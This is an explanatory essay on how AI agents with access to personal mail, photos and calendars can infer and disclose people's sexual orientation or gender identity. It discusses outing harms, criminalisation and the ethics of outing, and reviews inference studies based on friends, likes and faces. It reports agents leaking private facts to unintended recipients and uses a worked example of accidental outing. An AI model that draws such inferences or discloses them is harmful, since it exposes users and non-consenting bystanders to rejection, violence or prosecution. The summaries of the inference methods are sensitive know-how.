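# How AI agents should handle inferences about sexual orientation and gender identity

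## Agents, personal data and the steps from inference to disclosure

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over several steps, using tools and data that someone has given it access to. To book a trip, for example, an agent might search the user's mail for the dates, compare hotels, reserve a room and add the stay to a calendar. Tasks like this use personal data, which often contains clues to things its owner has told few people. From a few years of mail and photos, an agent can often conclude that its user, or somebody the user knows, is gay, bisexual or transgender, even though nobody has said so. The agent can reach that conclusion without keeping it, acting on it or telling someone else, so what it should do at each step is a separate question.

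### What an agent can see in 2026

In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that connects its Gemini assistant to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. It is off by default. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Josh Woodward (2026), the Google vice president in charge of Gemini, describes asking for the tyre size of his family's van while at a tyre shop. Gemini went beyond this request and suggested all-weather tyres, citing family road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in Photos. Later it read the van's licence plate from a picture and worked out the exact model from Gmail.

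*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), the company's technical account, explains how this happens. A user's mail and photos exceed, by orders of magnitude, the million tokens (word fragments) that the model can take in at once, so a separate engine searches the accounts and passes the model whatever looks relevant. When asked to list restaurants near a hotel, the model looks up the booking, the flight's arrival time and past restaurant reservations. It can also draw on old chats, searches and viewing history. The agent therefore reads material selected for the task rather than a complete file on anyone, and a question about dinner can pull in last year's Valentine's reservation.

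Newer agents run for longer and can access more of a user's apps and accounts. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), which presents the product to Australian subscribers, describes an agent that runs in the background on Gmail, Docs and Sheets even when the user's laptop is closed. OpenAI's Dots, released in September, each have their own cloud computer and browser. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that they can connect to more than 4,000 apps and carry context between ChatGPT, Slack and Teams. The Japanese edition of the launch post, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that a dot learns its user's preferences and ways of thinking as the two work together. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from its more expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that they can now sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords,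 and that Plus users in the US can approve purchases inside ChatGPT.

Some agents operate apps through the screen, as a person would, so they also see whatever is next to the thing they need. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of such agents, includes a protective prompt that forbids them to take content from neighbouring threads, files or events. The agents can also come across drafts, private notes, intake forms and medical logs, and the prompt puts these off-limits unless the user has named them.

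The user grants access, but most of what is in a mailbox was written by other people, and a photo library is full of other people's faces. Those people agreed to nothing. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) sorts the privacy incidents that language models cause into five kinds. One is indirect attribute inference, where a model deduces attributes such as someone's age or location from material that does not state them. The paper lists the victim in these cases as a bystander and assumes a malicious user, but an agent going through an inbox for a legitimate task could draw the same conclusions about the same bystanders.

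### Two attributes that no record contains

Sexual orientation is a person's pattern of attraction, which is distinct from their behaviour and from any label they use. For example, a man attracted to men may never have dated one. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or neither. A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex recorded at their birth.

Nobody can directly observe another person's sexual orientation or gender identity. A mailbox contains only possible signs of them, such as a hotel booking, a pharmacy receipt or a new name in an email signature. Even a person's own statement may be guarded, depending on whom they were telling.

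Google's lists of known errors illustrate how inferences from personal records go wrong. Woodward writes that hundreds of photos at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that a user loves golf, when the user goes there because of a son who plays. Venkatachary reports that the system has labelled a sibling as a friend and credited users with a relative's tastes, and that it might propose an anniversary dinner with a former partner. If the photos were from a Pride march, the same mistake would produce a false belief about someone's sexual orientation.

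### Four steps, and a man called Sam

Suppose Sam has given an assistant of this kind access to his mail, photos and calendar. His mail includes a confirmation for one double room in Lisbon for a week in August, booked in the names of Sam and Ben. Ben appears in many of Sam's photos from the past two years, and in March Sam booked a restaurant table with the note "anniversary". An agent could conclude that Ben is Sam's boyfriend. Sam's friends already know this, but his mother does not. Sam shares a holiday calendar with her so that she can see when he is away.

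The same mailbox holds messages from a colleague, Alex, who has asked Sam to cover for them during several clinic appointments. In the spring, Alex's email signature changed to a different first name. An agent could conclude from this that Alex is transgender, but it could easily be wrong, since people visit clinics and change their names for many reasons. Alex has never used Sam's assistant and may not know that Sam has one.

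Four steps lie between this mailbox and harm to either of them: forming an inference, storing it, using it and passing it on.

An assistant has to read something to form the inference, but the text need not mention the attribute. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of economic misalignment in personal agents, uses such text in its test inboxes. Each invented persona gets ten emails, two for each trait under study, with details from which a reader could infer the trait. The subject lines are the same whether the persona is high or low on the trait, so an agent has to open the emails to find out. As a check, the experiment includes a condition in which the agent can see the inbox but cannot open anything. Sam's Lisbon confirmation is similar evidence, because the room type and the second name suggest the attribute even though "Your booking is confirmed" does not.

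It is sometimes hard to tell from outside whether this step has happened. If Sam asks when he flies home, the assistant reads his travel mail and gives the same time whether or not the model has also connected Ben with the anniversary dinner.

At the storage step, it is useful to distinguish memory from inference. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) defines memory as the pieces of a user's earlier input that a system extracts and reuses, verbatim or paraphrased, to personalise a later answer. It defines inference as drawing conclusions about users that their input does not directly state. In the paper's example, Alice asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave. She has said nothing about her role at work, her relationship with her manager or her health, but a model can plausibly infer something about all three.

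Monteiro and colleagues describe this as two steps. The first extracts explicit facts from the messages, and the second derives attributes from those facts. They describe the mutual information between Alice's email and her health, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, as low. Outside knowledge about how workplaces run and how people generally behave makes the attribute recoverable. Other privacy research uses "inference" for both steps, which blurs the difference between what a system has seen and what it has concluded.

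In Sam's case, "Sam and Ben have a double room in Lisbon, 3 to 10 August" is a fact that the assistant may keep as a memory. The definition of memory refers to the user's own input, but an agent with access to a mailbox can also save what other people wrote, as in Alex's case. "Ben is Sam's boyfriend" is an inference, and if a system saves it in the same form as the fact, weeks later it can look like something Sam said. The research tool that Monteiro and colleagues built guards against this by giving each inference a confidence score and a link to the messages behind it. Deleting only the inference does little, because the assistant can draw it again as long as the booking stays in memory.

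Sood (2026) notes in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* that data in Google's Search Services History may remain after a user disconnects an app, or even deletes the original email or photo. According to Venkatachary, Google does not train its Gemini apps directly on the inbox, but it does train on prompts, responses, and the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" used to answer those prompts.

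An assistant uses an inference when the conclusion changes what it does. If Sam asks for weekend ideas and the assistant suggests a guesthouse popular with gay couples because of what it inferred about Sam's orientation, it has used the inference, though only Sam has seen the result. Advertising is another use. By default, Google does not personalise ads with content from Gmail, Drive or Photos, but Sood reports an exception for users who connect that content to Google services that carry personalised ads. Someone who is happy with personalised suggestions may well object to personalised ads. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were less comfortable with advertisers using such inferences than with the AI platform using them.

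Google aims to keep Gemini from making "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data, though Gemini will discuss such data if the user asks. Woodward and Venkatachary both state this rule in nearly those words, and both give health as the only example. The rule mostly limits what Gemini volunteers. Sam's mail stays connected, and anyone holding Sam's unlocked phone can ask the question.

Information is passed on when it reaches another person or system. Passing on someone's sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent is outing, which can do serious harm. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research paper on agents that leak information, describes three ways this typically happens, all of which could occur with Sam's holiday calendar. The assistant may send the protected fact itself, or more detail than the task needs, as with an entry that reads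 "Lisbon with boyfriend". It may put the detail where too many people can see it, for example by pasting the hotel confirmation into the event's description for Sam's convenience, where his mother can read it. Or it may leave the fact out but still supply enough for the recipient to work it out. "Lisbon, Sam and Ben" may be enough for Sam's mother, who has heard for two years about a flatmate called Ben, though it would mean little to a stranger.

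In a small trial by Staab and colleagues, an existing agent asked to send round a family reunion's itinerary revealed health needs, a separation and a planned marriage proposal to a vendor and the family group. Agents are also starting to manage shared calendars. *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* (Shane, 2026) announced in September that Google was opening its CC agent to households. *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family's unpaid intern* (Oberoi, 2026) describes how CC takes in what up to six people choose to send it and adds the dates it finds to a family calendar. Each member controls what they forward, but a forwarded email can still be about someone else in the household.

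The steps can occur out of order, and some may not occur at all. An assistant that pastes the Lisbon confirmation into the calendar may have concluded nothing about Sam, and his mother draws the inference herself. A rule that only forbade agents to infer sexual orientation would not prevent that disclosure. An agent might instead correctly conclude that Ben is Sam's boyfriend and use this to keep the room type off the calendar.

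### Contextual integrity

Sam does not mind that the hotel and Sam's friends have Ben's name, so calling the information private does not fully explain what is wrong with the calendar entry. Most research on agents and privacy deals with this through contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004 and 2009. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared the information, and a violation when it does not. Staab and colleagues list the five parameters that describe a flow: sender, recipient, data subject (the person the information is about), type of information, and transmission principle (the condition under which the information may travel).

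| Parameter | Hotel confirms the room | Assistant fills the shared calendar | Alex asks Sam for cover | Assistant drafts a note to the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Hotel | Sam's assistant | Alex | Sam's assistant |
| Recipient | Sam | Sam's mother | Sam | Sam's colleagues |
| Subject | Sam and Ben | Sam and Ben | Alex | Alex |
| Type of information | Dates, names, room type | Dates, names, room type | Clinic appointments | Clinic appointments |
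| Condition | The guests need it for their stay | She may know when Sam is away | In confidence, so that work gets done | The team may know who covers which day |

In both of the assistant's flows, the type of information stayed the same but the recipient and the condition changed. The condition shows what the assistant could have shared. Sam's mother is allowed to know when he is away, so the calendar entry only needs to say "Sam in Lisbon, 3 to 10 August". The team needs to know that Sam is covering on Tuesday, but not why. Under the same theory, an agent can also hide too much. If a friend who knows the couple invites Sam to dinner and the assistant replies as though Ben did not exist, it has misread the norms of that friendship, and Sam will have to correct the reply.

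The theory is less clear about an assistant that has concluded something and told no one. Staab and colleagues score only actions that change something or reach an outside party, so as not to penalise reasoning that never reaches a recipient. Monteiro and colleagues hold that norms also govern how a system generates an inference and whether it retains one. The two approaches agree about Sam and his mother, but they differ about Alex if the assistant notes "Alex is probably transgender" and does not share the note. A passing association during one task does Alex no evident harm, and compliance with a ban on it would be hard to check. But a saved note can surface in any later task, and Alex, unlike Sam, has no settings page on which to find and delete it.

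## Outing and the harm it does

Outing is revealing a person's sexual orientation or gender identity to others without their consent. It need not be deliberate or explicit. Sam's assistant would out him by accident if his mother inferred from the calendar entry that Ben is his boyfriend. Confirming someone's suspicion is also outing, because a person who only suspects may still think they are wrong.

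False attribution is telling people that someone is gay or transgender when they are not. It reveals nothing about the person, but people who hear it may react as if it were true. If Sam's assistant described Alex to the team as transgender, it would not know whether it was outing Alex or starting a false rumour.

Gossip about someone who is already out is not outing as long as it stays among people who know. Sam's friends can talk about Sam and Ben among themselves without outing anyone. But few people are out to everybody, and a friend who said the same things to Sam's mother, who doesn't know, would out him.

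When a system shows a conclusion about someone's sexual orientation or gender identity only to that person, it does not out them, because nobody else learns of it. The person may still find the conclusion unwelcome, particularly if they had not yet thought of themselves that way. If other people can see the screen and draw the same conclusion, displaying it outs the person.

### "Algorithmic outing"

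Justin Ellis of the University of Newcastle in Australia led a 2026 study of how outing happens on social media, based on in-depth interviews with 20 LGBTQ+ adults aged 18 to 60. According to the university's press release, *'Outed' by the algorithm*, the study's new term "algorithmic outing" means that a platform infers that a user is LGBTQ+ from what they like, follow or linger on, and the inference then becomes visible in the content it recommends.

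Several participants said that the algorithm "knew" they were queer before they did. TikTok, for example, had quickly filled their feeds with LGBTQ+ videos. Some found this validating, and others found it confronting or frightening, especially in public. Ellis points out that other people can see a phone screen on a bus or in a café, and that the algorithm doesn't account for that risk. To avoid unwanted attention, participants used privacy settings, kept several accounts or browsed without posting.

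According to The Advocate's *The first one to know you're gay?*, some participants welcomed the algorithm's accuracy, which helped them find local LGBTQ+ spaces and get to know other queer people. A 25-year-old lesbian from Newcastle had explored her identity by scrolling through videos on a profile without her name. Others worried that platforms that also recommend content by location might reveal an identity they were not ready to share. Participants wanted clearer consent and a way to leave sensitive content quickly when somebody might be looking, but they did not ask for recommendations to stop.

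Twenty interviews can show that people have these experiences, but not how common they are. The University of Newcastle's *LGBTQIA+ engagement with 'hybrid spaces' in the Hunter* (2023), which appears to be the call for participants, invited volunteers to talk about places where online and offline life overlap. People with strong feelings about this may have been more likely to reply. Everyone in the sample was LGBTQ+, so the study could not identify straight users whose feeds reflected a wrong inference about them. Many similar stories circulate online under titles like "TikTok Thinks I'm Gay", and Heggestad, in *Coming Out through Algorithms*, argues that they give the technology too much credit and overlook everything else involved.

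"Algorithmic outing" can mean revealing something to users about themselves or revealing it to someone else. Only the second is outing as defined above. Agents can do this when they show suggestions on lock screens or read them aloud in cars. Sam's assistant may recommend a guesthouse that suits him, but it would be wrong to display the recommendation while his mother is in the passenger seat.

### Evidence of harm

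The largest study of outing and mental health, *Stress of being outed to parents, LGBTQ family support, and depressive symptoms* (McCauley et al., 2024), analysed answers from 9,272 LGBTQ+ Americans aged 13 to 17, recruited through social media in 2017. Respondents were asked how stressful it was when their parents found out they were LGBTQ+ "without you telling them". This had happened to 2,795 of them (30%), of whom 69% called it extremely stressful and 7.9% reported no stress at all. The wording includes parents who found out by accident, so the result is relevant to accidental disclosure through a calendar entry as well as to deliberate outing by classmates.

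The outed teenagers also had more symptoms of depression, averaging 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.28 for the rest. This difference is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. They reported slightly less family support for their identity, averaging 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.44. The gap in depression was widest among transgender teenagers (1.85 compared with 1.54) and much narrower among cisgender teenagers (1.27 compared with 1.16).

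These gaps do not show how much of the depression outing caused. The survey questioned everyone only once, and hostile parents could make teenagers both more depressed and more likely to be outed, since teenagers with hostile parents have more reason to put off telling them, which leaves more time for the parents to find out some other way. The comparison group also combines teenagers who had told their parents themselves with those whose parents did not know, and it is hard to say what family support for an LGBTQ+ identity means in a family unaware of it. The answers about stress are better evidence that outing hurts, because they concern the event itself.

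McCauley et al. also looked for earlier research on outing and found little. In one study, peers had threatened to out 57% of gay, bisexual and other sexual minority boys. In another, 44% of LGBTQ+ young people had not talked to an adult at school about harassment because they feared their parents would learn of their identity. The threat of outing can therefore do harm even if nobody carries it out. A small study of South Korean gay men linked outing to more suicidal thoughts. The large teenage survey could not test for this link. Its researchers had dropped the question on suicidal thoughts because they were not asking for parents' consent.

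Outing does harm by taking away a person's choice of whom to tell, and when. That choice matters because the effects of openness depend heavily on how supportive the people around them are. Being out is not itself what does the harm. *Everybody Puts Their Whole Life on Facebook* cites a survey of more than 7,800 LGBTQ high school students in which those who were more open about their identity had higher self-esteem and less depression, despite experiencing more victimisation. *Disparities in Depressive Symptoms Between Heterosexual and Lesbian, Gay, and Bisexual Youth* cites another study, in which depressive symptoms were only weakly linked to whether young people thought others knew their orientation.

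The most serious harms are documented mainly in individual cases, which show what can happen but not how often. Young people whose parents reject them may have to leave home, and McCauley et al. give this as one reason some never come out. Some people lose their work. An American priest resigned from a senior church post in 2021 after a publication outed him using location data from an app. In 2015, a law student at Hitotsubashi University in Japan told a friend that he was gay and in love with him. Two months later, the friend outed him in a group chat of ten people. The student developed a panic disorder, and that August he fell to his death after a panic attack.

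A document alone can out someone. Before he was murdered, Ali Fazeli Monfared, a young gay man in Iran, had a military exemption card that revealed his sexuality. The campaigner Shadi Amin called the card a danger to him and petitioned the government to remove such information from the cards. ILGA World's *Pride Month*, an update from the international federation of LGBTI organisations, reports that after a US Supreme Court decision, new American passports must show the holder's sex assigned at birth. A transgender woman's passport can therefore out her to anyone who handles it. An AI agent that books flights could out her just by forwarding a scan of her passport to the organiser of a group trip.

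### Where same-sex relations are a crime

According to Stewart's *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90* (2026), 65 countries had laws against same-sex relations on 18 November 2026. The number had fallen from more than 90 at the start of the 2000s to 63 before rising again. Burkina Faso and Mali criminalised homosexuality in 2025, and Niger did so in June 2026. Then on 10 November the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from several former British colonies, struck down Trinidad and Tobago's ban. It was the court's first ruling on whether such laws are constitutional, according to Human Rights Watch's *Trinidad and Tobago* (2026). Seven UN member states prescribe the death penalty for same-sex activity, and the legal position is unclear in five more, according to GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew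 for first time*.

The count is only a rough guide to danger. It includes Indonesia, where the laws apply only in some regions, and many countries that do not enforce their laws. But enforcement can change quickly. ILGA World reports that Senegal tightened its existing law and set off a wave of arrests and violence. The count also leaves out Russia, where same-sex relations are legal but the state has declared the LGBTI movement an "extremist organisation", raided dozens of clubs and charged people with extremism.

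Most of these laws punish acts, so learning that a man is gay does not by itself prove a crime. But the police then know whom to investigate, and in a mailbox like Sam's they would find a booking for one double room and the name of the other guest. Outing one man can also expose other people. In Belarus after the protests of 2020 and 2021, the authorities made some detained gay men out themselves on video and name their partners, and pro-government channels then published the recordings.

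### The argument for leaving it to the person

The usual argument against outing has three premises: people should control who knows their sexual orientation or gender identity, a disclosure cannot be undone, and whoever outs someone cannot know how dangerous it will be. If all three are true, neither people nor AI agents should out someone without their consent.

*Honesty, Privacy, and Shame*, by Chambers and Homer, describes an old convention among gay people in the United States, under which you never reveal a gay person's sexuality to a heterosexual person unless you are certain it is not a secret, and you lie if you have to. One reason for the convention is that the person who is outed has to live with the consequences.

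People do not usually control facts about themselves in this way, though. Nobody asks a straight man's permission before mentioning his wife. Gabriel Rotello, who edited the magazine *OutWeek* when it became known for outing celebrities around 1990, called the practice "equalizing" because journalists would then treat homosexuality like heterosexuality. On this view, keeping the secret helps preserve the idea that homosexuality is shameful. This objection is serious and would probably succeed in a society without prejudice. But some parents throw their children out for being gay, and parents do not do this to children for being straight. As long as the consequences are so unequal, handling both facts in the same way does not treat gay and straight people equally.

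The second premise is hard to dispute. If the assistant outs Sam to his mother, he can never come out to her himself. Silence can also do harm, and research generally links hiding one's identity to depression. But if the assistant keeps quiet, the decision remains Sam's, and he can still tell her next week or in ten years.

An episode in Croatia illustrates the third premise. In 2024 the president, Zoran Milanović, mentioned in answer to a journalist's question that a government minister was gay. When the journalists chuckled, he seemed puzzled and said that the man was not in the closet. *In Defence of the Right to Out Others* (Kovačević 2026) describes the minister as living in a "glass closet", meaning that he lived openly but had never made a public statement, and other people were expected not to make one for him. If a head of state can misjudge what is public about a member of his own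 country's government, an agent can easily misjudge it about someone it knows only from email. It may not know that the recipient has a violent brother, or that a colleague is about to move to Senegal.

Sometimes the person disclosing does know the risks. For example, Sam's mailbox might contain a letter from his mother saying that she would love him whoever he brought home. That would make disclosure less dangerous, but it would still be Sam's decision, and an assistant that is unsure can ask him. He does not have to give permission explicitly. When he tells the assistant to book an anniversary dinner for himself and Ben, he has plainly agreed that the restaurant may know there are two of them.

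### An argument in favour of outing

Kovačević, a philosopher at the University of Belgrade, argues that the law should permit outing. He starts from the premise that inequalities based on prejudice are unjust. Contact between groups reduces prejudice, he says, but straight people have almost no contact with gay people as gay people unless they know who is gay. Anything that blocks disclosure therefore helps the injustice continue. He also argues that a right to privacy that forbids outing is not justified in itself, and concludes that such a right unjustifiably perpetuates injustice.

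He sees a free-rider problem, in which people who come out bear the hardship of changing attitudes and those who stay closeted benefit later. The problem is worst in what he calls "middle-equality countries", such as Croatia and Serbia, where coming out still brings hardship but life in the closet has become fairly comfortable. A man there can live with his boyfriend for years while neighbours politely call the boyfriend a roommate. Sam and his mother have a similar arrangement.

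The evidence on contact does not fully support the argument that outing people reduces prejudice. Kovačević relies on a meta-analysis by Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp, which found that positive contact between groups was associated with less prejudice. The original theory concerned people who meet as equals and cooperate towards shared goals. A family that learns a son's secret from a calendar may not have that kind of contact with him afterwards, or any contact. Even if outing many people did reduce prejudice, each of them would be harmed for the benefit of others without having agreed to it.

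Kovačević also limits his argument in ways that exclude most of what an agent might do. He defends the legality of outing, not its morality. He excludes information obtained illegally or received in confidence, which would include Alex's messages to Sam. He also leaves out transgender people, because for many of them passing, or being seen simply as the man or woman they are, is an important part of their identity.

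### Politicians who vote against gay rights

The best-known exception to the rule against outing is for politicians who are secretly gay and support anti-gay laws. In 1928 the German writer Kurt Hiller argued that solidarity among homosexuals did not extend to a cabinet member preparing a law against them. Barney Frank, a gay US congressman, said in 2006 that the right to privacy "should not be a right to hypocrisy". The British activist Peter Tatchell, whose group named fourteen Church of England bishops in 1994, called outing self-defence. In *Privacy and Outing*, Babst (2018) asks whether outing officials who campaign on their anti-gay records violates their privacy, given that anti-gay laws restrict the freedom of openly gay people.

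The philosopher Richard Mohr went further, arguing that outing was permissible and "an expected consequence of living morally", whether or not the person was a hypocrite. Critics compared outing to McCarthyism and said that it exposed gay people to attack. Mohr replied that the outing he defended did not appeal to anti-gay values and worked against them.

In the early 1930s, left-wing journalists outed Ernst Röhm, a close ally of Hitler. The German satirist Kurt Tucholsky was fighting the law against homosexuality, so he refused to join those who wanted to banish a man from society for being homosexual. Whatever activists intend, outing a politician works as a punishment only because voters or colleagues hold the prejudice that the activists oppose. It can also expose the politician's partner, who didn't cast the votes being criticized. Critics can attack a voting record without mentioning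 the politician's sexual orientation, but then they can't make the charge of hypocrisy, which may be what persuades people.

The exception has also been hard to limit. Oliver Sipple was a private citizen who helped save President Ford from an assassination attempt. Gay activists, including Harvey Milk, outed him, and the damage to his life later turned people against outing. *The Immorality of Publicly Outing Private People* would protect someone like Sipple, because it counts as "private" any closeted gay person who has never advocated anti-gay actions, including politicians, entertainers and people who are briefly famous.

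According to Brandon-Friedman, public discussion of political outing had largely faded by the mid-2000s without a consensus. It has since returned in Croatia, where the organisation Zagreb Pride published a list of LGBTQ+ candidates during the 2024 election campaign and a lawyer accused it of misusing personal data.

Even those who accept the exception have little reason to extend it to an agent acting on its own. Hiller, Frank and Tatchell all had in mind people who judge that a particular politician is doing enough harm to justify exposure, and who answer publicly for that judgement. An agent sorting a lawmaker's mail has made no such judgement and may have misread the evidence. A journalist who decides to publish can be held responsible.

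### The dead, the partly out and the wrongly labelled

Some people who oppose outing the living accept it for the dead. Thomas Mann married a woman, had six children and wrote in his private diary about his attraction to men. Scholars discuss this openly, and an agent that refused to do so would withhold ordinary literary history. It should still describe only the attraction the diary shows and not give Mann a label he did not use.

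Cases involving people who died recently are harder. In 2022 a Croatian activist outed a well-known journalist the day after the journalist's suicide, arguing that people should remember the man exactly as he was. The response was overwhelmingly negative, and many people said that staying in the closet had been his choice. A dead person can no longer lose a job or a home, but outing them may hurt a grieving family or expose a surviving partner who isn't out. An agent helping to write an obituary should let the people closest to the person who died decide whether to mention their sexual orientation or gender identity, though those people may disagree with each other.

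The most common hard case is someone who, like Sam, is out in only one setting. Calling him "out" or "not out" omits what an agent needs to know, which is who already knows. Being open online doesn't establish that either. The young woman in Newcastle, for example, explored her identity on a profile that did not carry her name. An agent that finds evidence of someone being out to one audience should not treat it as permission to tell another.

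Wrongly guessing that a straight or cisgender person is gay or transgender is not outing, but it can do much of the same harm. A father may throw his son out, or a mob may attack a man, because they believe he is gay, whether or not he is. In the 1950s the pianist Liberace sued the *Daily Mirror* for implying that he was gay, and won. After his death, a close friend said he had been gay all along. Outsiders could not tell from his denial alone whether it was true.

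A person may also have to give up some privacy to correct a wrong guess. Suppose Alex is not transgender, the clinic is treating them for epilepsy, and the new first name is one their family has always used. If Sam's assistant has told the team that Alex is transgender, Alex can either let the rumour stand or explain the clinic appointments to everyone at work.

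## How sexual orientation and gender identity are inferred, and how often the guess is right

How often a guess about someone's sexual orientation or gender identity is right depends partly on the evidence and partly on how common the attribute is among the people being considered. Sam's assistant is right if it concludes that Ben is Sam's boyfriend, but it may well be wrong if it concludes that Alex is transgender, and nothing in the mailbox would reveal the mistake.

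Researchers have studied sexual orientation much less than other attributes. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) reviewed 327 studies that used software to predict people's attributes from their online traces. Only seven predicted sexual orientation, while 241 predicted gender. Most of the gender studies sorted people into male and female, which does not show who is transgender.

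### Friends

In 2009 Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), showed that a man's Facebook friends could indicate whether he was gay. For a class on internet law and ethics, they analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from the MIT network. They measured what share of each user's friends identified as gay men, then used logistic regression to convert that share into a probability that the user was gay. Gay men had on average about seven times as many gay friends as straight men, according to the statistics blog FlowingData.

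The labels came from the men's own profiles, where 1,544 said they were straight, 33 gay and 21 bisexual, according to Boston Globe figures relayed by the technology forum DaniWeb. The students then ran the program on men who had not declared an orientation. They happened to know that ten of these men were gay, and the program picked out all ten.

This result is weaker than it sounds. A method that identifies only three-quarters of gay men would still identify all ten about 6% of the time. Because all ten men were gay, the check could not show how often the program mistakes straight men for gay men, and a program that called everyone gay would also have passed. *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users* (Lafsky, 2009) points out that the students had no way to check all their other predictions. *‘Too much information’* (Times Higher Education) reports that the pattern was weaker for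 women and bisexual people.

Hinds and Joinson describe two later studies that applied the same idea to people who had never joined Friendster, a social network that has since closed. The studies inferred these people's sexual orientation from what members had disclosed. This became easier as the network gained members and as members disclosed more. Methods based on friendships scored around 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

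Alex is in much the same position as those non-users, because everything Sam's assistant has on Alex comes from Sam's account. An agent that relies on who someone's friends are can also be wrong about Sam's straight friends. A straight man who has shared a flat with Sam, or who plays for a mostly gay football team, will have more gay friends than most straight men.

### Facebook likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers, who had an average of 170 likes each. They put the data in a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, marked 1 if the person had liked it and 0 if not. They then used singular-value decomposition to condense the columns into components, each of which summarises likes that tend to go together. For sexual orientation,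 they kept 30 components and used logistic regression to turn each person's values into a probability. They tested the model only on people they had left out of its training.

The model had an area under the curve (AUC), the same measure as the 0.80 above, of 0.88 for men and 0.75 for women. An AUC of 0.88 means that if you pick one gay man and one straight man at random, the model gives the gay man the higher probability of being gay 88% of the time.

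Some predictive likes were unsurprising, such as the No H8 Campaign, which supported same-sex marriage, but liking "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" was also a strong sign that a man was straight. Fewer than 5% of the users the researchers labelled gay had any link to an explicitly gay group, so the model relied mostly on popular pages that were each weak evidence, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. A model can therefore infer that someone is gay even if they carefully avoid gay content. Kosinski and colleagues expected search queries, browsing histories and card purchases to allow similar inferences, and an agent may have access to all of these.

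The labels came from the "Interested in" field on each profile. Users interested only in their own sex counted as homosexual (4.3% of men and 2.4% of women), and those interested in the opposite sex counted as heterosexual. The field records what people were willing to announce on Facebook, which may differ from whom they are attracted to. A closeted gay man who had ticked "women" counted as heterosexual, so giving him a high probability of being gay counted as an error.

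### Faces

In the best-known and most disputed study, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford collected 35,326 pictures from public profiles on an American dating site. They ran each picture through an existing face-recognition network, which turns a face into a list of numbers so that software can match two pictures of the same person. Then they trained a classifier to separate gay from straight people using only those numbers. Its AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women with one picture per person, and 0.91 and 0.83 with five. Kosinski and Wang wrote in *Author Note*, a long reply to their critics, that human judges did little better than chance.

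The Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, two large American LGBTQ organisations, called the study "junk science". Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell made a more detailed criticism in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*. They agreed that the pictures of gay and straight people differed, but argued that the differences came from grooming, style and how people photograph themselves, whereas Wang and Kosinski had emphasised the shape of the face.

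In one survey, 8,000 Americans answered 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women. Gay people of both sexes wore glasses more often than straight people, apparently because they liked how they looked in them. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, moustache or goatee than those attracted to men.

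Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then used the answers to do the same task as the classifier. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, you guess that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and you flip a coin if both or neither do. This is right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, on things like lipstick, hair length and working outdoors, raises that to 70%, almost equal to the classifier's 71% from a photograph. This is strong evidence that the classifier could reach its accuracy on women without detecting anything about their bones. They give no such figure for men, on whom the classifier did better.

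Wang and Kosinski reported that gay men tended to have narrower jaws and larger foreheads than straight men, and connected this to the theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest instead that straight men hold the camera lower, which makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. The face-recognition network that Wang and Kosinski used was meant to ignore the angle of the head but did not do so completely. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, trained a classifier on the same network's output, and it picked out the faces turned to the right without error in 576 pictures.

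Kosinski and Wang reply that the outline of the face alone gave over 70% accuracy for men and over 60% for women. They add that the classifier did about as well on Facebook pictures as on pictures from the dating site, so the dating pictures were not unusually revealing. Neither reply settles the question, because the outline also changes with the camera angle, and people choose their own pictures for Facebook just as they do for dating. Pictures that someone else took under standard conditions would be a better test. In an earlier study, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, human judges identified gay men with 58% accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves, but only 52% from pictures their friends had posted.

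Kosinski and Wang reply more convincingly that photographs would still reveal people's sexual orientation even if grooming explained the whole result, and that many grooming choices are unconscious. But the explanation affects who is at risk. If the result came from jaw shape, a man could be exposed even if he had told nobody he was gay. Hair, glasses and clothes are partly signals to other people, so they may reveal less about a man who is hiding his orientation. They also vary between countries and change with fashion.

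Two teams, Leuner in 2019 and Wang in 2022, have repeated the study on data they collected independently, and Kosinski and Wang count both repeats as successful. OpenGlobalRights, which publishes human rights commentary, reports that Leuner's study at the University of Pretoria scored 63% for men and 72% for women. The original result was therefore not a fluke of one set of pictures, although the score for men was much lower in Leuner's study. A repeat that doesn't control how the pictures were taken can show that photographs contain a signal, but not whether the signal comes from faces or grooming.

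The study also included only white Americans labelled either gay or straight. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society objected that these categories do not fit vast numbers of people. Kosinski and Wang answer that they tried to find a more diverse sample, and that leaving out bisexual people does not undermine the finding that software can distinguish gay people from straight people. They think that if some people in the sample were bisexual, correcting their labels would probably raise the score.

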